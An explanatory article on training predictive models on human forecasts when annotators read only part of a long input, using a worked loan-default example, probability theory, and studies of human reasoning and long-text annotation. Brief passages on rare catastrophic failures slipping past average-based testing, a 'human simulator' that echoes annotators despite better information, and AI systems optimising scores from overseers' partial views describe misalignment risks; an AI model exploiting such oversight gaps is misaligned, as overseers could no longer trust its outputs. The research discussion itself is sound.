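# Fine-tuning predictive models on human forecasts when humans cannot read the whole input

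## Models fine-tuned on human forecasts, and why anyone would train them

A predictive model takes a description of a case and returns the probability of some event. Developers usually train such models on records of what happened. They can also train them on human forecasts, in which case people look at each case and write down a probability, which the model learns to reproduce. This becomes difficult when a case comes with more material than a person can read, because people then forecast from part of it while the model receives all of it.

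A lender wants to know whether a company will default on its debt within two years. The input, x, is everything the model receives about the company, here a 900-page filing. The outcome, y, is 1 if the company defaults and 0 if it does not. An annotator, the person whose forecasts serve as training labels, reads 40 of the 900 pages. Those 40 pages are her view, v, and the probability she gives after reading them is her forecast, q. She relies on her prior beliefs for whatever her view leaves open, including her belief about the base rate, which is how often companies default overall.

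The lender would hardly build its model from nothing. It would start from a pretrained predictor, a model that has already learned from a large body of data (today often a large language model), and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for the task. For each example the model returns a probability p, and a formula called the loss measures how far p lies from the label. Training changes the model's internal numbers step by step so that the loss falls. A common choice is the cross-entropy:

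loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

For a given q, the loss is lowest when p equals q. If the annotator said 0.3, a model that returns 0.3 has a loss of 0.61, and a model that returns 0.9 has a loss of 1.64. The same formula works with q replaced by the outcome y, which is always 0 or 1. Forecasters also use the Brier score, the average of (p − y)². Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Neither formula includes a term for the 860 pages that the annotator did not open.

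*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026), an Oxford thesis, trains small language models on human forecasts. Its labels are the prices of the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket, a prediction market whose participants buy shares that pay out if an event happens. A share that pays one dollar and trades at 30 cents implies a pooled forecast of 30%. Training reduced the average cross-entropy of the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, from 1.66 to 0.42 against these prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored 0.62. The result concerns agreement with traders more than accuracy about events, because the models were scored against market prices, the same kind of number the small models were trained on. The traders could also read whatever they liked, while the models saw a few paragraphs of summarised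 news. This is the reverse of the lender's case, where the model can read more than the humans.

### Two ways in which the material can be too large

A single input, such as a legal record, a code base or the log of an AI agent, can be too long for a person to read. Forecasting now has an example too. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that supplies an average of about 20,000 documents with each question. At two minutes a document, a person would need about 670 hours to read the documents for one question. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) lists the ability to take in this much text among the structural advantages that language models may have over human forecasters.

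There can also be too much past data, D, for a person to read. D is the set of cases with known outcomes, from which a forecaster would learn how similar cases tend to turn out. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) samples its 3,000 test questions from more than 600,000 that Polymarket has resolved. Each question is short, but reading 600,000 of them at one a minute would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

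An annotator who misses page 612 of a company's filing lacks a fact about the company, while one who has read the whole filing but has never studied past defaults has the fact but doesn't know how much weight to give it.

### Why not train on what happened?

Hundreds of thousands of recorded outcomes are available, so training on forecasts instead needs a justification. One that forecasting researchers give is that outcomes are noisy. The right probability that a die shows six is 1/6, but the recorded outcome of any one roll is 0 or 1, and when a six does come up, a model that predicted 100% gets a lower loss than one that predicted 1/6. Levy tested how much this matters with school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. A model trained on the exact answers got about 75% of them right. Levy then treated each answer as a percentage probability and replaced the label with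 100 with that probability, and with 0 otherwise. A model trained on these labels got about 65% right, slightly below the 67.5% of a model that Levy had rewarded only for the format of its replies.

That run used 512 examples, and Levy has since written that a flaw in the reward formula weakens the outcome-based results. The noise in outcomes also shrinks as cases accumulate. Lee and colleagues conclude from a simple probability model that the market's forecast is the better label when there are few similar cases, and the outcome is better when there are many. Forecasts also have label noise (any difference between the label and the true outcome or its true probability), which more cases may not remove. A lender with 100,000 past loans on file would not switch to forecasts just to avoid the noise in outcomes.

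The more serious reason is that the target cases, D\*, may differ from the past ones. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to predict economic indicators during a boom and is then used in a downturn. Suppose the lender's past data come from years of cheap credit. "Companies with growing sales rarely default" may fit those data as well as "companies that can refinance rarely default", because nearly the same companies had growing sales and could refinance in those years. Once credit tightens, the two rules give different forecasts, and the past data don't show which rule is right. A network will still follow one of them or some mixture, depending on its inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to prefer some fitting functions over others.

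In *Learning the prior* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects to leaving the choice there. The preferred function may be the one with the smallest weights or the one that training reaches most easily, and he sees no reason why either should resemble what a thoughtful person would believe after studying the same data. A credit analyst has some idea of how refinancing works, and would find one rule more plausible than the other before seeing any cases. That sense of plausibility is the human prior, and human forecasts on the target cases are one way to get it into the model.

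Training on outcomes can still improve forecasts of events well after the training period. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports on models tested sixteen months after their training data ended, with the last training label dated 29 December 2023 and the first test decision on 1 May 2025. Forecasts improved at both model sizes, and the larger model, with 30 billion parameters, did better than every frontier model in the comparison. Existing models had predicted gains in 69 to 76% of tasks when the true share was 51%, and training also reduced this overprediction. But the training and test questions were all about share prices, and it remains uncertain how far such a result carries over to target cases that differ more from the training cases.

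Outcomes can also come too late or never. Levy notes that long-range questions can take years to resolve. A lender that writes ten-year loans on new terms, for example, has no completed ones to learn from. Lee and colleagues add questions without a clear rule for settling them, such as whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English education. They suggest labeling such questions with a later forecast, because some of the uncertainty will have cleared up by then, but nobody can check those labels. *notes on learning the prior*, an essay on Christiano's proposal, points out that where people cannot verify an answer, training may only be able to reward answers that seem likely to them.

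### Christiano's two warm-up cases

Christiano builds up his proposal from two easy cases. In the easier one, the past data D is small, there are few target cases, and human-level forecasts are good enough. Machine learning is then unnecessary, because a person can read all of D, learn what they can from it, and spend some time on each target case.

In the other situation, there are many target cases, say 100,000, but D is still small enough to read, or only a small part of D bears on each target case. Christiano would draw target cases at random, pay people to forecast them, train a network on those forecasts, and use the network to forecast the rest. The annotators extrapolate from past to future, here from cheap credit to expensive credit, and the network only has to generalize from some target cases to the others.

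The network's part is manageable because the labelled cases are drawn at random from the pool, so they don't differ systematically from the unlabelled ones. The developer can measure how well the step works by holding back 1,000 of the forecasts and comparing them with the model's output. If the error on each case lies between 0 and 1, as squared error does, the average over those 1,000 cases estimates the average over the whole pool with a standard error of at most 0.016. The developer can't run this check on a network trained on D and applied to D\*, because there are no labels for D\*. The check only measures how close the model's output is to the annotators' forecasts, so if the annotators are wrong about expensive credit, the model can pass and be just as wrong.

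In the comments on the essay, one reader asked whether this step had only moved the problem, since the network that imitates the annotators also has an inductive bias. Christiano answered that developers can draw as many cases from D\* as they like, and that neural networks are fine under those conditions. Another commenter said that two networks of different design, trained on the same forecasts, would still almost surely disagree on some inputs. This is correct, so inductive bias still has some influence here. Christiano later clarified that when he credited generalisation entirely to human beliefs, he meant generalisation from one distribution to another.

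A harder objection concerned rare failures. Suppose the network trains on N human answers and then handles 10N further questions from the same pool. It could give a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N). The chance that no such answer appears during training is about 90%, and the chance of at least one afterwards is about 63%. Measuring average quality will not reveal this behaviour. Christiano conceded that random sampling gives a bound on average quality, but that failures too rare to appear in training need some other remedy. He argued that without the human forecasts a developer would not know which answers on the target cases were good, and so could not begin testing for rare failures. He also granted that in practice the cases will drift between training and use, which he sees as part of the ordinary problem of making models robust.

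How much this concession matters depends on how people use the forecasts. In a later essay, *low stakes alignment*, Christiano describes situations in which any small group of decisions matters little and developers can retrain on new cases before harm builds up, so average performance is what counts. He asks that the total shortfall against a well-behaved model over T decisions stay within the order of ρk√T, where ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision and k is the delay, in decisions, before retraining takes effect. The shortfall per decision then shrinks as T grows. He can prove such a bound only for convex losses, which are mathematically convenient, and expects something similar for neural networks on looser grounds. Forecasts for thousands of small loans might meet these conditions, but a forecast that triggers one large, irreversible decision does not.

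Both warm-up cases assume that a person can read each target case, and can read D or the part of it that matters. When there is too much past data for anyone to read, Christiano proposes searching for a short background text, Z, that fits the data and that annotators then take as true. An input that is too long to read is a separate problem, and it changes what the labels mean.

### Three things the finished model might predict

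Suppose the annotator's 40 pages show growing sales and modest debt, and she forecasts a 10% chance of default. Page 612, which she didn't read, mentions a loan condition that the company is about to break. If she had read all 900 pages, she would have said 40%. Among companies with filings like this one, 55% default.

A model that predicts the outcome should return 55%. A model that predicts the annotator's actual forecast should return 10%, and one that predicts what she would say after reading everything should return 40%. Reading everything would raise her forecast by 30 points, but an error of judgement would still leave it 15 points too low, because she gives the broken condition too little weight even after reading page 612.

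Different people could reasonably want each of these numbers. The lender wants the 55% figure. Someone who shares Christiano's worry about how networks behave in unfamiliar situations might settle for the 40% figure, because it rests on all the evidence and on reasoning a person would recognise. An economist who studies how analysts behave would want the 10% figure.

The label in the training set is 10%, and the loss on this example is lowest when the model outputs exactly that. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained only on a market's forecasts will have trouble surpassing the market, and the same worry applies to a model trained on the forecasts of a single reader who saw 40 pages. But the model also receives page 612, and it may well have learned in pretraining what a broken loan condition does to a borrower. If it still outputs 10%, it is acting as a human simulator, a model that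 reports what the annotator would say even where it has better information. An output nearer to 40% or 55% must come from knowledge that fine-tuning left in place, or from other labels by annotators who happened to open similar filings at the right page.

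## What a human forecast contains when only part of the input was read

The best forecast for an annotator who has read 40 pages of a 900-page filing is P(y | v), the probability of default given her view v of the filing. This is the share of companies that default among all those whose filings would have given her the same view. Her expected cross-entropy is lowest when her forecast q equals P(y | v), because it has the same form as the training loss, with P(y | v) as the label and q as the prediction. The expected Brier score is lowest at the same value.

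If she has read nothing, P(y | v) is the base rate. Reading further may move her forecast up or down, but the change she expects on average is zero, because otherwise she should have adjusted her forecast already. Her forecast from a short view is therefore the average of the forecasts she might reach by reading further, weighted by their probabilities. Averages vary less than the numbers that go into them, so over many filings, forecasts from short views lie closer to the base rate than forecasts from longer ones. A single filing can be an exception if, for example, page one reports that the company has just missed a debt payment, which lets her forecast a high probability after one page.

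### A filing with 20 chapters

Suppose that every filing has 20 chapters and that 25% of filings contain a warning. The warning is in one chapter, which is equally likely to be any of the 20, and nothing else in the text is related to default. The default rate is 68% for companies with a warning and 4% for those without one. The base rate of default is 0.25 × 0.68 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.20.

The annotator reads five chapters. If she finds the warning, which happens in 6.25% of all filings, she forecasts 0.68. If she doesn't, the filing may have no warning, or it may have one among the 15 chapters she left unopened. When a filing has a warning, she misses it with probability 15/20 = 0.75. When it has none, she is certain to see none. Bayes' rule then gives

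P(warning | none seen) = (0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 1) = 0.20

Five chapters without a warning have lowered the probability of a warning from 25% to 20%. Her forecast is

q = 0.20 × 0.68 + 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.168

She gives this same forecast for 15 out of every 16 filings. One in five of those filings has a warning. A person who had read everything would forecast 68% for the filings with a warning and 4% for the rest.

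An identity from probability theory, the law of total variance, shows how much she has learned:

Var(y) = Var(q) + E[Var(y | v)]

Var(y) is the uncertainty about defaults before any reading, here 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. Var(q), the variance of her forecasts across filings, is the part of that uncertainty resolved by her reading. E[Var(y | v)] is the average uncertainty left after she reads her view, and it is also her expected Brier score. The table gives Var(q) and E[Var(y | v)] for different amounts of reading.

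| Chapters read | Chance of finding a warning | Forecast if she finds none | Var(q) | E[Var(y \| v)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.200 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 0.168 | 0.015 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 12.5% | 0.131 | 0.033 | 0.127 |
| 15 | 18.75% | 0.089 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.040 | 0.077 | 0.083 |

After five of the 20 chapters, 0.145 of the original 0.160 remains. Reading the other 15 would remove another 0.061. The last 0.083 would remain even after a full reading, because some companies with a warning survive and some without one default. The first five chapters, a quarter of the total, therefore remove only about a fifth of what a full reading would remove.

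The identity holds for an annotator who is calibrated and uses everything in her view. Calibration alone is a weaker condition. If 20% of the companies default, an annotator who wrote 20% on every filing would be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts would have no variance and would not distinguish the companies that default from those that don't. The lender can compute Var(q) from the forecasts alone, before any loan has matured. But a large variance shows that the forecasts are informative only if the annotators are calibrated, and checking calibration requires outcomes.

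### How people use base rates

Real annotators' forecasts deviate from P(y | v), and each deviation adds to the expected error. The expected Brier score of these forecasts is E[Var(y | v)] plus the average squared difference between them and P(y | v).

The best-known departure is base-rate neglect, in which people give new evidence too much weight and the base rate too little. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) traces the idea to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1973 experiments. It also describes the opposite pattern, conservatism, in which people revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. Ward Edwards reported this pattern in 1968.

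Both patterns can appear in one problem. In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) gave two groups of online participants the same arithmetic in different words. One group read about two urns. A computer picks urn A with probability 25% and urn B with probability 75%. 80% of the balls in urn A are green, and 20% of the balls in urn B are green. The computer draws a green ball, and the participant estimates the probability that it came from A. The other group read about a hit-and-run accident in a city where 25% of the cabs are Green and the rest are Blue. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time reports a Green cab.

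The correct answer is 57% in both versions. In the urn version, many people answered 25%, which is the base rate, and others answered 80% or 50%. The mean was 52%, but hardly anyone answered near that. In the cab version, far more people answered 80% or close to it, and the mean was too high. Participants earned a bonus for answers within five points of the correct one, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. For the lender, the wording of the annotation form may therefore shift the labels even if the filings stay the same.

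The share of people who ignore the base rate entirely varies by task. In an experiment with abstract problems, *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) found that about 12% of predictions matched Bayes' rule and about 5% ignored the base rate entirely. The average participant gave the base rate a weight of 0.45, where 0 means ignoring it. The same paper cites Maya Bar-Hillel's 1980 study of the cab problem, in which about 10% of participants gave the Bayesian answer and 36% ignored the base rate. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) found that base-rate neglect was common, but that a small subset of participants in the same experiment overused the base rate.

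In the filing example, an annotator who overuses the base rate keeps her default forecast near 20% whatever she reads. An annotator who ignores base rates treats filings with and without a warning as equally common. After reading five chapters without finding a warning, she puts the probability that the filing contains one at 43% instead of 20%, and she forecasts a default probability of 31% instead of 16.8%. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, show that neglect can make people overreact to new information and still leave their beliefs too moderate on average. The 31% forecast is too moderate in that it is closer to 50% than the evidence supports.

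*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) used an experiment and data from betting and financial markets to show that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Five chapters without a warning are weak evidence, so an annotator who overreacts to them would forecast less than 16.8%. Base-rate neglect would raise her forecast, and it is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger. Participants in the urn and cab problems were also given the relevant percentages, whereas a credit analyst has to estimate the 25%, the 68% and the 4% from experience and can get those wrong as well.

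### Whether people allow for what they have not read

An annotator can also forget that she has not read the whole filing. If she finds no warning in five chapters and assumes the whole filing has none, she forecasts 4%, although 16.8% of companies with no warning in those chapters default. This mistake adds 0.015 to her expected Brier score, which cancels the gain from reading and returns her score to 0.16, the same as if she had forecast the base rate without reading anything. If she made the same mistake after reading fewer than five chapters, she would do worse than the base-rate forecast.

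*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested for this mistake in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. In one condition, 75 participants estimated the average of eight numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw only four of the eight, but they knew how the computer drew the numbers, so they could count each hidden one as 100, the mean of the six possible values. Someone who saw 150, 130, 130 and 110, for example, should have answered 115. This is another form of shrinkage to the base rate. Half the numbers are hidden, so the correct estimate is halfway between 130, the average of the visible numbers, and 100.

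Some participants made the full correction, and a considerable fraction averaged only the numbers on the screen, which gives 130 in this example. Few consistently made a partial correction. In the main version of the experiment, the computer hid numbers that contradicted the participant's first guess. When Enke showed stand-ins for the hidden numbers, participants' estimates came very close to the correct ones, so they could do the arithmetic. Feedback on six earlier tasks did not reduce neglect of the hidden numbers, but an on-screen reminder to think about them cut it by about half.

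Enke also found more neglect when the visible numbers were harder to average, and suggests that people busy calculating have less attention left for what is missing. Dense accounts might have the same effect on an annotator, though the experiment varied only the arithmetic. An annotation form could easily include a similar reminder that 15 chapters remain unread, along with a question about what they might contain.

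People also feel well informed when they are not. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 people whether a school running out of water should merge with another. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral fact. The other participants read the neutral fact and only one side's arguments. These participants rated their information as just as adequate as the control group did, and they were more confident in their recommendation (71 against 65 on a scale of 100). In the control group, 55% recommended merging, and the share was 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the case for merging and 32 points lower among those who had read only the case against.

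Half of the people who had read one side then received the other side's arguments. Overall, they then recommended a merger about as often as the control group, and their confidence fell from 71 to 67. These people had little reason at first to suspect that half the arguments were missing, while an annotator knows that she skipped 15 chapters. But Enke's participants also knew that numbers were missing, and many of them ignored this. Annotators' reported confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have read enough.

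### Forty seconds with a long passage

The experiments described so far involved little reading. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) measured how much worse people answer questions about a real text when they have too little time to read it. Its dataset contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles of up to 6,000 words. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gets 25% right.

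The dataset's questions came from 22 hired writers, who read each passage in full before writing questions about it. Five annotators then answered each question under a time limit. They could study the question and the answer options for as long as they liked. Pressing a button then showed them the passage for 40 seconds, which they could use to skim it or search it for keywords. After the passage disappeared, they had five more seconds to choose an answer. Each question also received three or five separate annotations from people who were told to read the whole passage first and had no time limit.

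The timed annotators chose the correct answer 48.2% of the time. Annotators without a time limit agreed with the final answer key 91.2% of the time, but their own votes had helped determine that key. To get an independent figure, Pang and colleagues had three new people read each of 20 passages and answer its questions, 367 in total. The majority answer was correct for 93.5% of the questions.

If the timed annotators either found the answer or guessed at random, their score of 48.2% means they found it for about 31% of the questions. They improved with practice, from 39.5% correct in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned better ways to search. On control questions that a quick search could answer, they scored 83.8%.

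The gap between timed and untimed readers is probably larger than it would be for ordinary questions, because the question writers received a bonus for each question that most timed annotators got wrong and most full readers got right. Pang and colleagues classed a question as hard if most timed annotators got it wrong, which was true of half the dataset. Full readers judged that only 26% of these hard questions required a third of the passage or more, though they often disagreed with each other about this. Many hard questions are therefore difficult because the reader has to find a short piece of relevant text, as with the warning in the filing.

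A forced choice also hides the annotator's uncertainty. A timed annotator who has found nothing relevant still has to pick an answer, and her label looks the same as one from someone who found the decisive sentence. If she could give probabilities, she could put 25% on each of the four options. QuALITY did not collect probabilities, so its results can't show whether people under time pressure would do this.

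Full reading was affordable in QuALITY partly because each reader answered 20 questions about one passage. The task took 50 to 60 minutes, or at most three minutes per question. A lender who wants only one forecast per filing has to pay for a full reading for every forecast.

### People who have already read the book

The cost rises quickly with length. For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues had people check language models' summaries of whole novels. The summaries were divided into 3,158 claims, and the novels averaged 121,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The researchers considered it infeasible to pay people to read books that long only to check summaries. They also ruled out famous novels, because the models had probably been trained on them and their summaries. They hired 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure, and bought electronic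 copies of 26 of those books for them to consult. Even without the first reading, the work took about 11 hours and cost $200 per book.

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach for NoCha, a dataset about 67 books averaging 98,500 words. At 250 words a minute, a book of that length takes about six and a half hours to read. Readers wrote pairs of claims about each book, one true and one false. For six of the books, a second person who had read the same book labelled 152 of the claims, and 148 labels (97.4%) matched the first reader's.

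Annotators judged that one or two sentences were enough to check 12.4% of a sample of 121 pairs, that a longer continuous passage was enough for 39.7%, and that the other 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book. These pairs are harder for a partial reader than the filing example, where a single chapter contains everything that matters. If two chapters had to be read together to reveal a risk, an annotator who opened five of the 20 chapters at random would have both only about 5% of the time.

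More recent evaluations have mostly avoided asking people to read the whole text. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) had annotators judge machine-written books averaging 49,000 words from five randomly sampled passages per book. It attributes their weak agreement with each other partly to the length of the books and partly to the subjective questions. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compared human and machine translations using excerpts of about 8,000 words, and paid each reader $110 for about four hours' work on the two versions of one excerpt. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) calls it impractical to scale up human annotation of stories longer than 100,000 tokens, and takes its evaluation criteria from points that existing readers had raised. In *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026), ten paid annotators scored answers to questions about whole books,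 but they could compare those answers with a reference answer as well as the text.

A forecast has no reference answer until the outcome is known. It is also harder to hire people who already know the material than it is for novels, because few people read company filings for pleasure. An analyst who read a filing in full two years ago may remember what happened to the company and report that instead of making a forecast.

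## What the model learns from labels based on partial reading

Each training example pairs a filing with a forecast. The model receives all 20 chapters, but the forecast is based on only the five the annotator read, and the data usually don't record which five. Another annotator might have read other chapters and given a different number for the same filing. The model can return only one number per filing, so training pushes it toward a compromise between the possible forecasts.

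With squared error the compromise is easy to find. Let q̄ stand for E[q | x], the average of all the forecasts that annotators might have given for input x. For any output p,

E[(p − q)² | x] = (p − q̄)² + Var(q | x)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the term before it is zero when p = q̄. Cross-entropy gives the same answer. It is linear in q, so averaging over the possible labels just replaces q with q̄:

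E[loss | x] = −[q̄ log p + (1 − q̄) log(1 − p)]

This is lowest at p = q̄. Given enough labels and a flexible enough network, training therefore leads to

f(x) = E[q | x]

If every annotator gives the best forecast for her view v, P(y | v), then the model's forecast f(x) is the average of P(y | v) over the views an annotator might have had of the filing. Each annotator averages over all the filings that would look the same from her five chapters, and the model averages over all the sets of five chapters she might have opened. How much the model learns depends on how those chapters are chosen.

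### Fixed views and random views

Suppose every annotator reads chapters 1 to 5. They all see the same text and, apart from random inconsistency, give the same forecast, so E[q | x] is q. The model learns to return 0.68 if the first five chapters contain a warning and 0.168 if they don't. A warning in chapter 12 never changes a label. If a pretrained predictor initially raises its forecast for such a warning, its loss goes up, and training pushes the forecast back down. More labels only make the model match the annotators' forecasts more closely. The model therefore acquires the annotators' shared blind spot, an error they all make because none of them reads the relevant part.

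Now suppose each annotator reads five chapters picked at random. A filing without a warning always gets the label 0.168. When a filing has a warning, a quarter of annotators find it and forecast 0.68, while the others forecast 0.168. The average is

0.25 × 0.68 + 0.75 × 0.168 = 0.296

The model predicts a 29.6% chance of default for filings with a warning, wherever it appears in the filing, and 16.8% for filings without one. The true default rates are 68% and 4%, so the model ranks the filings correctly, but its probabilities are too close together.

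The table compares the forecasters by log loss, the cross-entropy against actual outcomes, measured in bits. The available information is the base rate's loss minus the ideal forecast's loss, 0.722 − 0.408 = 0.314 bits.

| Forecaster | Forecast with a warning | Forecast without | Log loss (bits) | Share of available information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate alone | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.722 | 0% |
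| Annotator, five chapters | 0.68 or 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.669 | 17% |
| Model, fixed views | 0.68 or 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.669 | 17% |
| Model, random views | 0.296 | 0.168 | 0.607 | 36% |
| Ideal forecast | 0.68 | 0.040 | 0.408 | 100% |

The model trained on random views captures about twice as much information as any of the people who labelled its data. The lender needs only one forecast per filing for this. Of 10,000 filings, about 2,500 have a warning, and about 625 of those are labelled 0.68. The network only has to treat the 2,500 as alike, although the warnings differ in wording and position. A pretrained predictor probably does this better than a network trained from scratch.

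Real annotators fall between these two cases. The timed readers in QuALITY searched for keywords, and a credit analyst probably reads the same few chapters every time. If each annotator reads chapters 1 to 4 and one of the remaining 16 at random, she still reads five chapters and still forecasts 0.168 when she finds no warning. But the model now returns 0.68 for a warning in chapter 3 and only 0.20 for the same warning in chapter 12, because only one annotator in 16 reads chapter 12.

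The gap between 0.20 and 0.168 is also harder to learn. With fully random views, the average label for filings with a warning is four standard errors above 0.168 after about 190 labelled filings. With the mixed reading pattern, reaching four standard errors takes about 1,200 labelled filings when the warning is outside the first four chapters. Both figures assume that the developer already knows to compare filings with and without warnings. A network that has to discover this in 900 pages of text will need more filings.

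### What recalibration can repair

Once some loans have matured, the lender can recalibrate the model by replacing each output with the default rate among companies that received that output. With random views, 68% of the companies given 0.296 default, and 4% of those given 0.168 do. Recalibration therefore turns the two outputs into the ideal forecasts and lowers the log loss from 0.607 to 0.408. This doesn't require many outcomes. Of 200 matured loans, about 50 would have a warning and 150 would not, so the standard errors of the two default rates would be about 7 and 2 percentage points.

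With fixed views, recalibration changes nothing because the model's outputs already match the observed rates. Of the companies given a 0.68 probability of default, 68% default, and of those given 0.168, 16.8% do. The companies at 0.168 include some with a warning in chapter 12 and many with no warning, and no adjustment can separate the two groups because the model gives both the same number.

Random views don't guarantee a correct ranking. Suppose some filings contain a milder warning, repeated in every chapter, and 40% of those companies default, while the other filings are as before. Every annotator sees the mild warning and forecasts 0.40. The model then returns 0.40 for the mild warning and 0.296 for the serious one, because most annotators miss it. Recalibration methods that keep the outputs in the same order can't correct this. The lender would have to estimate a separate default rate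 for each output, which requires data on more outcomes and fails if both kinds of filing get the same output.

### The limit on a single label

It may seem impossible for a model to know more than its labels contain. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states when this is so. Let I(y; q) be the mutual information between the outcome and the forecast, which is the number of bits by which knowing q can lower the expected log loss in predicting y. If the annotator learns about y only through her view, and the choice of view depends on nothing but the filing and chance, then

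I(y; q) ≤ I(y; v) ≤ I(y; x)

In the filing example with random views, I(y; v) is 0.053 bits and I(y; x) is 0.314 bits. A single forecast can't provide more than 0.053 bits about y for the company it describes, however anyone processes it later.

The model faces a different limit because it predicts a new company's outcome from the company's filing, not from a forecast about that company. It applies a rule learned from forecasts about thousands of other companies. The inequality limits I(y; f(x)) to I(y; x), the full 0.314 bits. Under random views, the model reaches this limit because it gives one output for filings with a warning and another for filings without one. Its remaining excess loss of 0.199 bits comes entirely from wrong probabilities, so recalibration can remove it. Under fixed views, f(x) depends only on chapters 1 to 5, so the limit falls back to 0.053 bits.

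With unlimited labels, the developer would know exactly how forecasts are distributed for each kind of filing, but nothing more about outcomes. If two kinds of filing receive the same distribution of forecasts, the model can't learn from the labels to treat them differently, so any difference in its output must come from pretraining or inductive bias.

### Why good calibration can hide a restricted view

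The model trained on fixed views ignores three quarters of every filing and is perfectly calibrated. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, define calibration in a way that explains how this can happen. Their definition uses a grouping function, Φ, which sorts inputs into groups. A predictor is calibrated if there is some Φ for which

p(y | x) = P(y | Φ(X) = Φ(x))

so that the output for each input is the average true probability over its group. Φ can disregard any part of the input. A predictor that returns 50% heads for every coin is calibrated if all the coins are fair, and also if half of them land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time.

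Johnson and colleagues remark that training a calibrated predictor is therefore roughly the same as having an optimal predictor that is given only a restricted view of its input. The view can be restricted even when the model receives the whole input. A model that receives a whole filing but can't interpret the tax notes makes the same forecasts as an optimal predictor given the filing without them. For the model trained on fixed views, Φ records only whether chapters 1 to 5 contain a warning, and the model's forecasts are the best possible given that fact.

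The model trained on random views is badly calibrated, with an output of 0.296 for companies that default 68% of the time. A lender who compared the two models by calibration alone would choose the one that ignores chapters 6 to 20, although log loss and the Brier score both favour the random-view model. The spread of the forecasts is also misleading, because the random-view model's outputs carry more information than the annotators' forecasts but vary less across filings, with a variance of 0.003 against 0.015.

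Johnson and colleagues also propose a way to detect such gaps, by collecting two independent answers to each question and training the model to predict both. After predicting the first answer, the model sees it and predicts the second. If the model already knows the true probabilities, the first answer tells it nothing new. In the example with biased coins, a model that can't tell them apart gives heads 50% at first. After seeing one head it should give 82%, because the coin is now probably one of those that favour heads. The estimated squared error of its original forecast is

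p(heads) × [p(heads | heads) − p(heads)] = 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.50) = 0.16

This is correct because the true probability, 90% or 10%, is always 0.4 away from 50%, and 0.4² = 0.16. For fair coins, the second forecast stays at 50% and the estimate is zero. Johnson and colleagues tested the method on ambiguous photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The models trained with this method estimated their own errors better than ensembles of networks and four other existing methods.

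For the lender, this would mean paying two annotators per filing. But the method measures how far the model is from the annotators' answers, which can be far from the outcomes. If both annotators read chapters 1 to 5, a model that predicts their forecasts perfectly gets an estimated error of zero, whatever chapter 12 contains. The result would be the same if each read her own random selection, because 0.296 is the correct average of their forecasts.

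The lender could instead give both annotators the same five randomly chosen chapters. For a filing with a warning, the model would assign a probability of about one quarter to an annotator forecasting 0.68. Given that one annotator had forecast 0.68, it would assign a high probability to the other doing the same. The lender could use large changes like this to identify filings whose forecasts depend heavily on which chapters people read.

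### Showing the model only what the annotator read

The developer could also leave the unread chapters out of the training examples. The model would then learn E[q | v], the average forecast for a given set of five chapters, and would receive complete filings only after training. This approach requires a record of which chapters each annotator read.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) considers a related problem, in which people judge an AI system's behaviour from partial observations. If the human only lacks information, so that a more capable reader of the same observations would learn nothing else important, Lang and Forré recommend training the model on those observations alone, so that its input matches what the human saw. They suggest that the model could in theory generalise to complete records afterwards. Usually the model reads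 the complete record from the start, and Lang's earlier work found that this causes problems once an AI system optimises for the resulting scores.

In the filing example, the model would learn to return 0.68 for five chapters with a warning and 0.168 for five chapters without one. If it then applies the same rule to all 20 chapters, it returns the correct 0.68 for a warning in any chapter, but 0.168 instead of 0.04 when there is none. Its log loss is 0.494 bits, so it captures 72% of the available information, compared with 36% for the model that saw whole filings during training. If annotators had read different numbers of chapters, their forecasts for filings without a warning would also be lower the more chapters they read, and the model might extend that pattern to about 0.04 for 20 chapters.

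The model may do badly on complete filings because no training example had 20 chapters. The developer can hold back some forecasts and test the model on other five-chapter views, but that doesn't show how it does on complete ones. Christiano proposed randomly sampling target cases so that a model wouldn't have to generalize to a different kind of input. Training on whole filings avoids this problem, but the model then learns how often annotators overlook things.

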